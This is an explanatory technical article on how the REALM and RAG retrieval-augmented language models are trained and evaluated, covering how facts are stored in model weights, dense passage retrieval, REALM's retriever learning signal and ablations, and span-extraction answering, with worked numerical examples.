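# REALM, RAG and tracing a language model's answers to documents

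## Why is it hard to see where a language model's answer comes from?

REALM and RAG are two question-answering systems from 2020. A team at Google Research built REALM (retrieval-augmented language model), and a team at Facebook AI Research, with colleagues at two universities, built RAG (retrieval-augmented generation). Both systems search a large collection of text, English Wikipedia in the original experiments, before they answer. Their builders wanted to improve accuracy and let people see what text an answer was based on. An ordinary language model doesn't let people see this because of how it learns facts.

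### How facts get into a model

A language model is a neural network that gives each possible word a probability based on the surrounding text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps. A model can have anywhere from about a hundred million to over a trillion of them. Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge body of ordinary text without human labels, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the words in the text slightly more probable. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a much smaller set of examples of one task, such as questions paired with answers.

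REALM is pretrained by masked language modelling, a method that Google's BERT model made popular. Some words in a passage are blanked out and the model has to fill them in. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "The ___ is the currency ___ the UK", where the missing words are "pound" and "of". English grammar is enough to supply "of", but supplying "pound" takes a fact about the world, and a model that does so reliably must have picked up that fact from its training text. Nobody entered the fact directly; the model learned it as a by-product of a very large number of small corrections. The same is true of the fact needed to complete "Einstein was a ___-born scientist", an example from a Google blog post about the system (Chang and Guu, 2020). Most of today's chatbots run on models that predict the next word instead of a hidden one, but facts get into their weights in the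 same way.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced RAG, call this store of facts parametric memory.

### Answering from the weights alone

Open-domain question answering is the standard test of how many facts a system can draw on. The system receives a question on any subject ("What is the currency of the UK?") but no document known to contain the answer. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compare the usual version to an open-book exam, since the system may search a collection of text. For their closed-book version, they fine-tuned T5, a Google model that writes its answers word by word, to respond to the question without any other text, so any correct answer had to come from the model's weights.

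Answers are usually scored by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one of the reference answers after minor tidying, such as lowercasing and removing punctuation. This is harsh on a model that phrases its own answers. When Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that exact match had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong. One question asked where the US launches space shuttles from. The reference answer was "florida", so T5 was marked wrong for naming a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center. After correcting for such cases and dropping questions that nobody could answer without more context, they estimated their model's accuracy at 57.8%, compared with an automatic score in the mid-thirties. Exact match is still useful for ranking systems, but small differences in score between a system that copies its answers and one that writes them mean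 little.

Larger versions of T5 scored higher. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, T5 scored 25.9 with 220 million parameters and 32.6 with 11 billion. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the same increase in size raised its score from 23.8 to 42.3.

### Finding, reading and correcting a stored fact

Roberts and colleagues acknowledged as a drawback that their model "distributes knowledge in its parameters in an inexplicable way" and makes up plausible answers when it is unsure. Guu and colleagues had the same complaint about parametric memory in general, writing that it is difficult to tell what facts a network holds or where it holds them.

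Researchers have since tried to find where in the network a fact is stored. One method, causal tracing, starts from a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The experimenter adds noise to the words naming the subject, which in this example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the network's original internal state at a few neighbouring layers (successive stages of the computation) and checks whether the answer returns. If it does, those layers seem to be where the fact is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, overwriting the fact should work best there, but it did not. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success,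 and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

Work from 2026 suggests that a language model's answer may not come from any single place in the model. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes several interchangeable computation paths for the same fact, which often skip layers. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), the parameters that support a fact also differ with the task used to ask for it. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, made some progress toward storing facts in a known place. They derived a formula for building a network layer that stores a chosen set of facts, and changed the facts by swapping the layer for another. This is a proof of concept with purpose-built layers, though, and a model that has learned its facts from the web does not keep them in a separate layer like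 this.

Reading facts out of the weights is at an equally early stage. *Imprint Reader* (2026) trains a model to describe what another round of training has just added, given only the change in the weights. A single, isolated change like this is much easier to interpret than the accumulated changes from a whole pretraining run.

The practical test is whether a fact can be corrected, and editing methods do poorly at it. Their developers had reported success rates of around 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six of these methods to questions that a Llama 2 model had got wrong. When asked again under ordinary conditions, the edited models answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average. Much of the gap arose because the earlier tests fed the model the correct answer word by word as it wrote and cut off its output at the right length. After 1,000 edits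 in a row, success fell to about 10%.

Further training does not solve the problem. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on twenty invented facts, one after another, including that the metal "Zorvathine" melts when cooled. When each round of training only repeated the new fact, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. The original model, without this training, got 91% when the fact was placed in its prompt, though the grading was somewhat more lenient. Even when the trained model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase that training had given to the probability of the bare statement. A wrong answer therefore does not show that a fact is gone from the weights, and anyone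 who needs to remove a fact has no simple way to check that they have done so.

### The cost of storing more

Guu and colleagues also objected that a network's size limits how much it can hold, so covering more facts took ever larger and more expensive models. This has mostly held up. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training cannot do much about such a limit, because an obscure fact cannot be worked out from other facts. For example, recording the year a museum opened takes about 9 bits, even if the year is already known to fall within a particular 500-year period. Li asked 93 open models 1,400 factual questions and found that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying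 the model's size by the same factor. Newer models did not measurably beat older ones of the same size on these questions, although they do on reasoning tests.

The strongest evidence against a fixed number of weights per fact comes from *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained very small models on random made-up facts, with far more careful tuning than in earlier studies, and found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the worse figures in earlier work to too little training. But their count leaves out the table that holds a row of weights for every entity, and that table grew with the data. The largest set had 49,920 facts, each of which could be repeated up to 40,000 times in training. Web text mentions most obscure facts only a handful of times,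 so for now the result is better evidence of how much networks could store than of how much they learn in pretraining.

### Looking the answer up

The retrieve-and-read approach instead leaves the facts as text and searches them. A retriever takes the question and picks out a few passages from a corpus, the collection of text it can search. A reader then produces the answer from the question and those passages. Lewis and colleagues call the corpus non-parametric memory, in contrast to the parametric memory in the model's weights.

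*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, a system whose two-part design later systems followed. Its retriever compared the words in the question with those in about 5 million Wikipedia articles, giving rare words more weight, and returned the five best matches. Its reader, a neural network, then marked the run of words most likely to be the answer. Keyword search is quick, but it depends on the question and the article using the same words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The sentence that answers it says that Sala Baker portrayed "the villain Sauron" and doesn't contain the words "bad guy".

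Dense retrieval deals with this by comparing lists of numbers instead of words. One neural network turns the question *q* into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in Karpukhin and colleagues' system, and another does the same for each passage *p*. The relevance score is the inner product of the two vectors:

sim(*q*, *p*) = E_Q(*q*) · E_P(*p*)

Here E_Q and E_P are the two networks, and the dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions of the two lists and adding up the results. With toy vectors of two numbers, a question at (2, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 against a passage at (3, 1), but only 2×0 + 1×3 = 3 against a passage at (0, 3). Training on questions with known good passages raises the scores of matching pairs above those of mismatched ones, and "bad guy" and "villain" end up close together. A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the system can compute all 21 million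 passage vectors in advance and only has to find the highest-scoring ones at question time.

With dense retrieval, 78.4% of questions in Natural Questions had the answer somewhere in the top 20 passages, compared with 59.1% for a strong keyword method. Keyword search did better on one of five datasets, SQuAD, whose question writers could see the passage and tended to reuse its words. But dense retrieval is harder to interpret. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the positions in a dense vector do not stand for particular words. A person can read the retrieved passage but cannot tell from the vector why it scored well, whereas with keyword search they can list the words that matched.

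Four systems took DrQA's design in this direction within about a year. ORQA, introduced in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019), was the first to train a dense retriever and a reader together using only questions and their answers. It scored 33.3 on Natural Questions. REALM (February 2020) added retrieval to pretraining, so that the model searches Wikipedia while filling in blanks, and scored 40.4. DPR (Karpukhin and colleagues, April 2020) scored 41.5 without any special pretraining, using a retriever fine-tuned on pairs of questions and passages. RAG (May 2020) combined DPR's retriever with a pretrained model that writes its answers freely, and scored 44.5. The best closed-book T5 had about 11 billion parameters and scored 35.2, lower than REALM, which had 330 million.

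Both teams also claimed an advantage that exact match does not measure. Guu and colleagues wrote that in question answering "users would require provenance for a predicted answer to be trustworthy", and that each item in REALM's memory is tied to a document. Lewis and colleagues described RAG's memory as "human-readable", which in their view made the model somewhat interpretable, and as "human-writable", since anyone could update it by editing the text. Even Roberts and colleagues, who argued for the closed-book approach, granted that open-book systems usually give some indication of the information they used. A user who doubted the answer "pound" could read the passage behind it.

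## How does REALM learn which passages to consult?

REALM pretrains its retriever using only ordinary text with some words hidden. Training raises a passage's score for a sentence when the passage makes the hidden words easier to predict, and lowers it when the passage doesn't help. This avoids the need to collect questions paired with passages known to answer them, which DPR's retriever learned from.

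Guu and colleagues explain the idea with the sentence "We paid twenty ___ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop", where the missing word is "pounds". To fill the blank unaided, a model must have stored which country the palace is in and what money that country uses, and must connect the two. The sentence "Buckingham Palace is the London residence of the British monarchy" identifies the country, so the retriever should earn a reward for finding it, even though it doesn't mention money. Because training rewards a passage for helping with a prediction, whether or not it states the fact in question, a retrieved passage may not be evidence for that fact.

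### One pretraining step

REALM's pretraining uses two bodies of text. One supplies the sentences with blanks, and in the original experiments it was either Wikipedia or a collection of English news articles. The retriever searches the other, a copy of English Wikipedia from December 2018 that Guu and colleagues split into just over 13 million passages. Each passage has up to 288 word pieces, which are the words and word fragments that BERT works with.

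REALM starts each training step by hiding a name or a date in a sentence, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969". These are called salient spans. BERT's own training hides words at random, and filling in many of those blanks, such as a missing "of", would not help train the retriever. A named-entity tagger (a separate BERT-based model that marks names in text) finds the names, and a text-matching pattern finds the dates. The program then picks one of these spans to hide.

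Next comes the search. One BERT network turns the masked sentence *x* into a vector, and another turns each passage *z* into a vector, using its title and its text. As in DPR, the relevance score *f*(*x*, *z*) is the inner product of the two vectors. A function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*(*z* | *x*) = exp *f*(*x*, *z*) / Σ_z′ exp *f*(*x*, *z′*)

The left-hand side is the probability of retrieving passage *z* given the sentence *x*. The softmax divides the exponential of each passage's score by the sum of the exponentials for all passages, so the probabilities add up to 1. In a corpus of two passages with scores of 7 and 3, the probabilities would be 0.98 and 0.02.

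Reading all 13 million passages for every sentence would be far too slow, so REALM reads only eight. Seven are the highest-scoring passages from Wikipedia, and the eighth is the null document, an empty passage. Dropping the rest does little harm as long as their probabilities are close to zero.

The reader, a third BERT network, takes the candidates one at a time. It processes the sentence and the passage as a single sequence, so its prediction for the blank can draw on any word in either. Its output is *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*), the probability of the correct hidden words *y* given that passage. When the hidden span consists of several word pieces, the reader multiplies their probabilities. The same answer now has eight different probabilities, one for each candidate, and REALM combines them by marginalising over passages. It weights each probability by how likely the retriever was to pick that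 passage, and adds them up:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ_z *p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) *p*(*z* | *x*)

Training then adjusts the weights of the retriever and the reader together to increase the logarithm of this total. Guu and colleagues trained for 200,000 steps, with 512 sentences per step, on 64 of Google's machine-learning chips.

### The signal that reaches the retriever

The reader learns from this much as an ordinary BERT model does. The retriever, which predicts no words itself, affects the total only through the retrieval probabilities *p*(*z* | *x*), so its learning signal has to come through them.

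Suppose the score of one passage *z* rises by a tiny amount. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so *z* gains and every other passage loses a little. For the softmax, the probability of *z* grows at the rate *p*(*z* | *x*)[1 − *p*(*z* | *x*)], and the probability of any other passage *z′* shrinks at the rate *p*(*z* | *x*) *p*(*z′* | *x*). To find the effect on the total, multiply each of these changes by the probability of the right words under that passage, and add them up. The result simplifies to

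*p*(*z* | *x*) [*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x*)]

Training raises the logarithm of the total, and the slope of a logarithm is one divided by its argument, so the last step is to divide by *p*(*y* | *x*). This gives the retriever's learning signal for passage *z*:

*r*(*z*) = [*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x*) − 1] *p*(*z* | *x*)

The fraction compares how well the reader predicts with this passage against how well it predicts on average, where the average gives more weight to passages that the retriever favours. A passage that does better than average has a fraction above 1 and a positive signal, and training pushes its score up. A passage that does worse has its score pushed down. (Guu and colleagues give this formula in the main text of their paper. The last line of the appendix where they derive it has an extra *p*(*z* | *x*) inside the bracket, which does not follow from the line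 before and is evidently a slip.)

A small example with three candidates shows the formula at work:

| Candidate | Retrieval probability | Probability of the right words | Product | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.33 |
| Passage B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | +0.50 |
| Null document | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.17 |

The products add up to 0.30, which is *p*(*y* | *x*). With passage B, the reader gives the right words a probability of 0.8, or 2.67 times the average. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 0.3 gives +0.50. The retriever gave passage A the highest probability, but the reader did worse than average with it, so its score falls.

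If training shifted the three scores by exactly these amounts, the retrieval probabilities would become about 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17, and the probability of the right words would rise from 0.30 to 0.43. Real training takes far smaller steps, and it cannot change one score alone because the same weights produce the scores for every other sentence and passage.

The formula also shows when the retriever learns nothing. A passage outside the eight candidates receives no signal, however useful it would have been. And if the reader predicts equally well with every candidate, all the fractions equal 1, so the signals are zero. Both situations can arise, and several of REALM's design choices exist to avoid them.

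Guu and colleagues also show that if one passage makes the right words certain and all the others make them impossible, the retriever gets the same signal as it would if a person had labelled that passage as correct. In less clear-cut cases, several passages share the credit. By Bayes' rule, each passage's signal equals its probability once the right words are known (its document posterior) minus its probability before.

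Other ways of using the reader's success to train the retriever seem to work about as well. Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) compared four methods in *Atlas*, a paper on a later model pretrained with retrieval. One used the same sum over passages as REALM. Another rewarded a passage according to how strongly the reader attended to it, and a third according to how much worse the prediction was without it. After fine-tuning on only 64 examples, the four versions scored between 40.9 and 45.0 on Natural Questions, with the REALM-style sum at 43.3. With 1,024 examples the order changed, and Izacard and colleagues found no systematic difference between the methods.

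### Four safeguards

Some blanks need no outside knowledge, even when they hide a name, as in "Marie Curie and her husband Pierre ___". In such cases, small chance differences between irrelevant passages could raise or lower their scores. With the null document included, training can consistently credit it when retrieval was unnecessary. Guu and colleagues also compare how well the reader does with a real passage and with the null document, which provides no evidence. They call the difference the passage's retrieval utility.

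A different problem arises when the sentences with blanks also come from Wikipedia. The most helpful passage for each sentence is then the one it was taken from, because the reader can copy the hidden words from it. That passage would get a large positive signal, and over many training steps the retriever would learn to find exact copies of sentences and little else, which is useless for answering questions. REALM and Atlas therefore exclude the source passage from the candidates. Taking the sentences from news articles largely avoids the problem, since the articles are not in the corpus. That version of REALM scored 40.4 on Natural Questions, slightly higher than the 39.2 of the version that used Wikipedia sentences.

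The third safeguard deals with the start of training. If the retriever's vectors are still poor, it returns passages unrelated to the sentence, and the reader learns to ignore them. The reader then predicts equally well with any passage, so every signal is zero and the retriever can't improve. Guu and colleagues call this a "vicious cycle". To avoid it, they first train the retriever on the inverse cloze task, which Lee and colleagues had devised for ORQA.

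A cloze exercise gives the context and hides some words. The inverse cloze task gives a sentence and asks for its context. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with a passage about zebras, from which they remove a sentence beginning "They are generally slower than horses". The remaining text covers the animals' four gaits and their habit of zigzagging when chased. The retriever has to match the sentence *q* to its own context *b* among the contexts of all the other sentences in the same training batch:

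*P*(*b* | *q*) = exp *S*(*b*, *q*) / Σ_b′ exp *S*(*b′*, *q*)

Here *S* is the inner product of the two vectors, and the sum runs over the contexts in the batch. The removed sentence never mentions zebras, so the retriever can't just match words. It has to learn that a sentence about outrunning predators belongs with a text about a hunted animal. Matching words is still useful in a search, so Lee and colleagues left the sentence in its context in 10% of the examples. The exercise needs no human labels, because any text can be split this way.

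In *End-to-End Training of Neural Retrievers for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Sachan, Patwary and colleagues (2021) measured how much this kind of warm start helps. They tested retrievers on Natural Questions before training them on any labelled questions. A retriever with BERT's weights and no further training ranked a passage containing the answer in its top five for 3.9% of questions. It did so for 32.3% after training on the inverse cloze task, and for 41.7% after further training on masked salient spans, as in REALM.

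### Searching with an index that goes out of date

The fourth safeguard concerns the search for the passages whose vectors have the largest inner product with a given vector, which is known as maximum inner product search. Google's ScaNN software does this approximately. It uses an index, a data structure built in advance from all the passage vectors, which avoids comparing the given vector with every one. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the passages with the largest inner products are also the most probable.

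The index depends on the passage vectors, which change each time training adjusts the network that produces them. One step of REALM's pretraining processes 512 × 8 = 4,096 sentence-passage pairs. Keeping the index exactly up to date would mean recomputing 13 million vectors after each step, over three thousand times as many passages as the step processes.

REALM lets the index lag slightly behind the model. While one job trains the model, it periodically sends a copy of the current weights to a second job, which uses them to recompute all the passage vectors and build a new index. Training continues with the old index until the new one arrives, about every 500 steps. REALM uses the outdated vectors only to select candidate passages. It then recomputes the candidates' probabilities with the current weights, so each candidate receives the correct training signal. The only harm is that passages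 the old index misses get no signal, even if they would now score well.

When Guu and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on questions, they stopped updating the passage vectors. They built the index once and froze the network that encodes the passages, because they judged that pretraining had already produced good vectors. They kept training the reader and the network that encodes the question.

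Refreshing the index is a considerable expense. Izacard and colleagues estimate it, as a fraction of the cost of the rest of the training, with the formula

*N* × *P*_retriever / (4 × *B* × *K* × *P*_reader × *R*)

where *N* is the number of passages, *B* the number of examples per step, *K* the number of passages read per example, and *R* the number of steps between refreshes. The two *P*s are the parameter counts of the retriever and the reader, and the 4 reflects the extra work of training a network compared with only running it. Atlas had 37 million passages, 64 examples per step, 20 passages per example and a reader about 25 times the size of its retriever. Refreshing every 1,000 steps then adds about 30%. Refreshing twice as often would double that.

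*Revela* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that needs no index during training. It trains a retriever alongside a model that predicts the next word in each of a batch of 16 short pieces of text. While predicting one piece, the model can also use the other 15, weighted by the retriever's scores. Raising the score of a helpful piece improves the prediction, so the retriever learns from prediction alone, as in REALM, but without searching a corpus. However, only the texts in the batch can serve as evidence. Cai and colleagues put pieces of the same document into the same batch, an idea based on the "hard negatives" used to train other retrievers, which are wrong candidates that closely resemble the right one. On a code search test, their retriever scored 2.8 points higher than a 7-billion-parameter retriever trained on labelled pairs.

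### Which parts matter

Guu and colleagues tested several of these choices by changing one at a time. For each version, they report exact match on Natural Questions after fine-tuning, and recall at 5, the percentage of those questions for which the right answer appears in the top five passages. They measured recall before any fine-tuning, so it shows what the retriever had learned from pretraining alone. The last three rows swap in parts of ORQA, which has the same design and the same warm start but no REALM pretraining.

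| Version | Exact match | Recall at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Hiding random words | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Hiding random spans of words | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Index 30 times staler | 28.7 | 15.1 |
| REALM's retriever with ORQA's reader | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| ORQA's retriever with REALM's reader | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| ORQA | 31.3 | 13.9 |

The stale index hurt performance the most. With a refresh only about every 15,000 steps, recall was barely higher than ORQA's, so the retriever had learned almost nothing. Exact match was 2.6 points below ORQA's, which means this version would have done better without REALM pretraining. Guu and colleagues suggest that refreshing even more often than every 500 steps might improve the results further.

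The choice of what to hide also made a large difference. When random words were hidden, as in BERT, the whole procedure gained only one point of exact match over ORQA. This is surprising because *SpanBERT* (2019), an earlier study of what to hide when training an ordinary BERT model, found that hiding named entities was often about as good as hiding random spans, though random spans were the better choice on all but one task. Guu and colleagues' explanation is that an ordinary BERT model can learn something from any blank, if only some grammar, while REALM's retriever learns only from blanks that a passage can help to fill, and random masking produces too few of these.

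This may depend on how good the retriever already is. Izacard and colleagues hid random spans when they pretrained Atlas, and the model still did very well. But its retriever had already been thoroughly trained in another way, and they did not try salient spans for comparison. *MaskSearch* (2025), a method for pretraining AI agents that use a search tool, extends the idea of hiding salient spans. It uses a language model to choose the spans, and adds specialist terms and numerical values to the names and dates.

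In the bottom rows of the table, REALM's retriever alone accounts for 6.1 points of its 6.9-point advantage over ORQA, and its reader alone for 4.0. The two gains overlap, but the retriever matters more. Izacard and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that pretraining Atlas mainly teaches the language model to use the passages it receives. When they kept the retriever fixed throughout pretraining, the average score on three tasks after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples was 51.1, compared with 49.6 to 51.4 when the retriever learned too.

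The different starting points probably explain much of this disagreement. REALM's retriever began with a recall of 13.9, so it had more room to improve, and it gained 24.6 points from training on masked salient spans. Sachan and colleagues' retriever began at 32.3 after the inverse cloze task, gained only 9.4 points from masked salient spans, and ended up at a similar level. The comparison is rough because the two teams split Wikipedia into passages differently and tested on different questions. The gain also disappeared when Sachan and colleagues fine-tuned their retrievers on the full set of labelled questions. The retriever with masked-span training then found the answer in its top five passages 71.9% of the time, and the one with only the inverse cloze task did so 72.1% of the time. Masked spans helped most when fewer than about 40% of the labelled questions were available, so REALM's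 way of learning is most useful when labelled data is scarce.

The published ablations do not include a version without the null document or without the ban on the source passage, so the case for these two safeguards rests on reasoning. Guu and colleagues also did not report how much the results vary between runs, but other researchers' attempts to reproduce them give some idea. Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, reran REALM and scored 38.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 40.4 in the original paper. Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM*, repeated the fine-tuning from the pretrained model and scored 39.4. A difference of about a point could therefore be noise, including the 0.8 points between full REALM and the version with ORQA's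 reader. The effects of masking and of the stale index are much larger.

Balachandran and colleagues also found that changing the original fine-tuning made REALM more accurate. They raised the score to 42.8 by replacing the approximate search with an exact one, training on 16 questions at a time instead of one, and giving the reader ten passages instead of five. They made these changes together, so the result does not show how much the approximate search alone had lowered the score.

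Recall at 5 is also an imperfect measure of what the retriever has learned, because it counts a passage as a success if the answer appears anywhere in it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama, whose answer is seven. A passage that describes Alabama as one of seven states with a certain tax on food contains the word "seven" but doesn't help answer the question.

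### The "Fermat" example

Guu and colleagues show the effect of retrieval on a single sentence. The sentence explains why an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with a straightedge and compass, and ends "because 3 is a ___ prime". The missing word is "Fermat". Fermat primes are a rare kind of prime number, and a regular polygon whose number of sides is a Fermat prime can be drawn with these two tools.

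The REALM paper reports that BERT, which doesn't use retrieval, gave the right word a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. REALM's reader gave it 1.0, after rounding, when given a passage about the number 257. REALM's total probability for the word over all eight candidate passages was 0.129.

The first figure, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, is so small partly because BERT splits "Fermat" into three pieces and multiplies their probabilities. The average for each piece is about 0.00002, which is still a very poor guess, and the rise to 0.129 is large even allowing for the split.

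The gap between 1.0 and 0.129 shows how much the retriever still had to improve. The passage about 257 made the right word practically certain, so it added its full retrieval probability to the total of 0.129. That retrieval probability therefore cannot have been more than 0.129. At least 87% of the weight was on other candidates, most of which must have been little help. If this sentence came up in training, the passage could receive a signal of up to +0.87, which would push it strongly towards the top of the list.

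The passage describes 257 as a Fermat prime and concludes that a polygon with 257 sides can be constructed with a compass. It is clearly relevant, and a person who read it would see where "Fermat" came from. But the part that Guu and colleagues quote does not state that 3 is a Fermat prime. REALM's reader completed the sentence by analogy with 257, or with the help of something already in its weights. The training signal would reward this passage just as much as one that stated the fact.

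## How does REALM turn a passage into an answer?

After pretraining, REALM can fill in blanks, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions. Guu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on questions paired with answers, about 79,000 of them for Natural Questions. The input *x* is now a question, such as "What is the currency of the UK?", and *y* is the answer, "pound". The retriever still searches Wikipedia, and REALM still adds up the answer's probability over the passages. In its last step, the reader now selects a run of consecutive words from a passage as the answer, instead of predicting hidden words. This method, called span extraction, relies on the answer appearing word for word in some passage.

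### Scoring the spans

As in pretraining, the reader processes the question and one passage as a single sequence, and its BERT network produces a vector for every word piece. Each vector depends on the whole sequence, so "pound" in a sentence about money gets a different vector from "pound" in a sentence about weight.

To score a span *s*, REALM takes the vector of its first word piece, *h*_START(*s*), and the vector of its last, *h*_END(*s*). It joins the two end to end and feeds them to a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which outputs one number:

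*g*(*s*) = MLP([*h*_START(*s*); *h*_END(*s*)])

Lee and colleagues, whose fine-tuning set-up REALM reuses, limit spans to ten word pieces. Even so, a passage has over 2,000 possible spans, and several of them may match the answer. The probability of the answer given passage *z* therefore sums over all the matching spans, a set written *S*(*z*, *y*):

*p*(*y* | *z*, *x*) = Σ_s∈S(z,y) exp *g*(*s*) / Σ_s′ exp *g*(*s′*)

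The sum in the denominator runs over every span in the passage. Suppose "pound" occurs twice in a passage, the exponentials of its two scores are 3 and 1, and the exponentials of all the other spans' scores add up to 1. The probability of "pound" in that passage is (3 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.8. If the retriever gave the passage a probability of 0.5, the passage contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the total for "pound".

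The system uses this sum for training. To answer a question, ORQA adds each passage's retrieval score to the scores of its spans and outputs the single best combination of passage and span. The weights of repeated mentions are then no longer added together. In the example, a word that occurred once with a weight of 3.5 would be chosen over "pound", whose two mentions have a combined weight of 4. The advantage is that every answer has an exact start and end point in one passage.

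### What fine-tuning changes

The passage vectors and the index stay frozen during fine-tuning, so the retriever can learn to find different passages only by changing how it encodes the question as a vector. Fine-tuning also updates the reader and its new span-scoring network. To answer a question, REALM reads only the five highest-scoring passages, and the whole model runs on one machine with a 12-gigabyte graphics card.

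The training data gives the answer to each question but not the passage that supports it, so Lee and colleagues treat any span that matches the answer as correct. They also train the retriever with a second objective that takes less computation and doesn't involve the reader. It raises the scores of any passages in the top 5,000 that contain the answer. Training skips a question if no match is found, which happened with fewer than 10% of questions.

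Matching words is a crude way to test whether a passage supports an answer. Balachandran and colleagues give the example of a question about which president supported the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency. REALM retrieved a passage about President Richard Nixon's "southern strategy" that, in the part they quote, does not mention the agency. Training still counts the passage as good because it contains Nixon's name. A reader that copied the name from this passage would give the right answer and its precise location, but the passage would not support the answer.

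### The results in 2020

Guu and colleagues tested REALM on three sets of questions whose writers did not already know the answers. Besides Natural Questions, they used WebQuestions, which came from Google's search suggestions, and CuratedTREC, which came from the logs of older search engines. The scores are exact match:

| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
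| REALM, pretrained on news | 330 million | 40.4 | 40.7 | 42.9 |
| REALM, pretrained on Wikipedia | 330 million | 39.2 | 40.2 | 46.8 |
| ORQA | 330 million | 33.3 | 36.4 | 30.1 |
| T5, closed-book | 11.3 billion | 34.5 | 37.4 | not tested |

These were the best results on all three sets when the paper came out. (The T5 figures are from concurrent work by Roberts and colleagues, whose published scores on Natural Questions differ slightly.)

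The most direct comparison is with ORQA. The two systems share the same design, warm start, training questions and fine-tuning settings, so REALM's pretraining alone accounts for its 7.1-point gain over ORQA on Natural Questions.

T5 is 34 times as large as REALM and has no corpus to search. It also writes its answers rather than copying them, and exact match penalises written answers more than copied ones. But T5 had the advantage of pretraining that included over 100,000 reading-comprehension examples from SQuAD. The result shows that a fairly small model with a corpus could beat a very large one without one, but not how much of REALM's lead came from the corpus rather than the other differences.

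CuratedTREC has only 694 test questions, and its scores are less stable. When Balachandran and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the news version, it scored 39.3 instead of 42.9. The gap between the two REALM versions on this set may therefore mean little, but the gap between REALM and ORQA is too large to attribute to this instability.

### How much better the same design could do

Balachandran and colleagues also examined the sources of REALM's errors. On the development questions of Natural Questions, the five passages contained the right answer 63.3% of the time, but REALM answered only 35.6% of the questions correctly. The reader thus failed on over two fifths of the questions whose passages contained the answer. Its real failure rate is somewhat lower, because some of those passages, like the one about Nixon's strategy, contain the answer only by coincidence. The retriever also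 caused errors, since the answer was in the top 5,000 passages for 91.1% of the questions but in the five passages for only 63.3%.

Their first change, fine-tuning at a larger scale, raised the test score from 39.4 to 42.8. They then added a training signal that rewarded the retriever for finding passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. This brought the score to 43.2, a gain small enough to be noise. Giving the reader 100 passages instead of ten when answering raised it to 44.8 without further training, and the benefit levelled off at around 120 passages. Adding a component that reordered the passages before reading did not help.

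Balachandran and colleagues concluded that the original REALM was significantly undertrained. They matched RAG's score of 44.5 without changing REALM's design. The original four-point gap between the two systems is therefore poor evidence that writing an answer works better than copying one.

A more controlled comparison also found no general winner. *Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (2022) built both kinds of reader from the same pretrained models and tested them on several reading-comprehension datasets. The reader that wrote its answers did better with T5, while the extractive reader did better with BART, the model that RAG uses to write. All the datasets had answers that could be copied from the text, which suits extraction.

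### Where the guarantee comes from

REALM copies from passages only after this fine-tuning. In pretraining, the reader fills each blank by scoring all of the roughly 30,000 word pieces in BERT's vocabulary. A passage can make some of them more probable, but the reader can still predict a word that appears in no passage. It can even predict a word from the empty null document.

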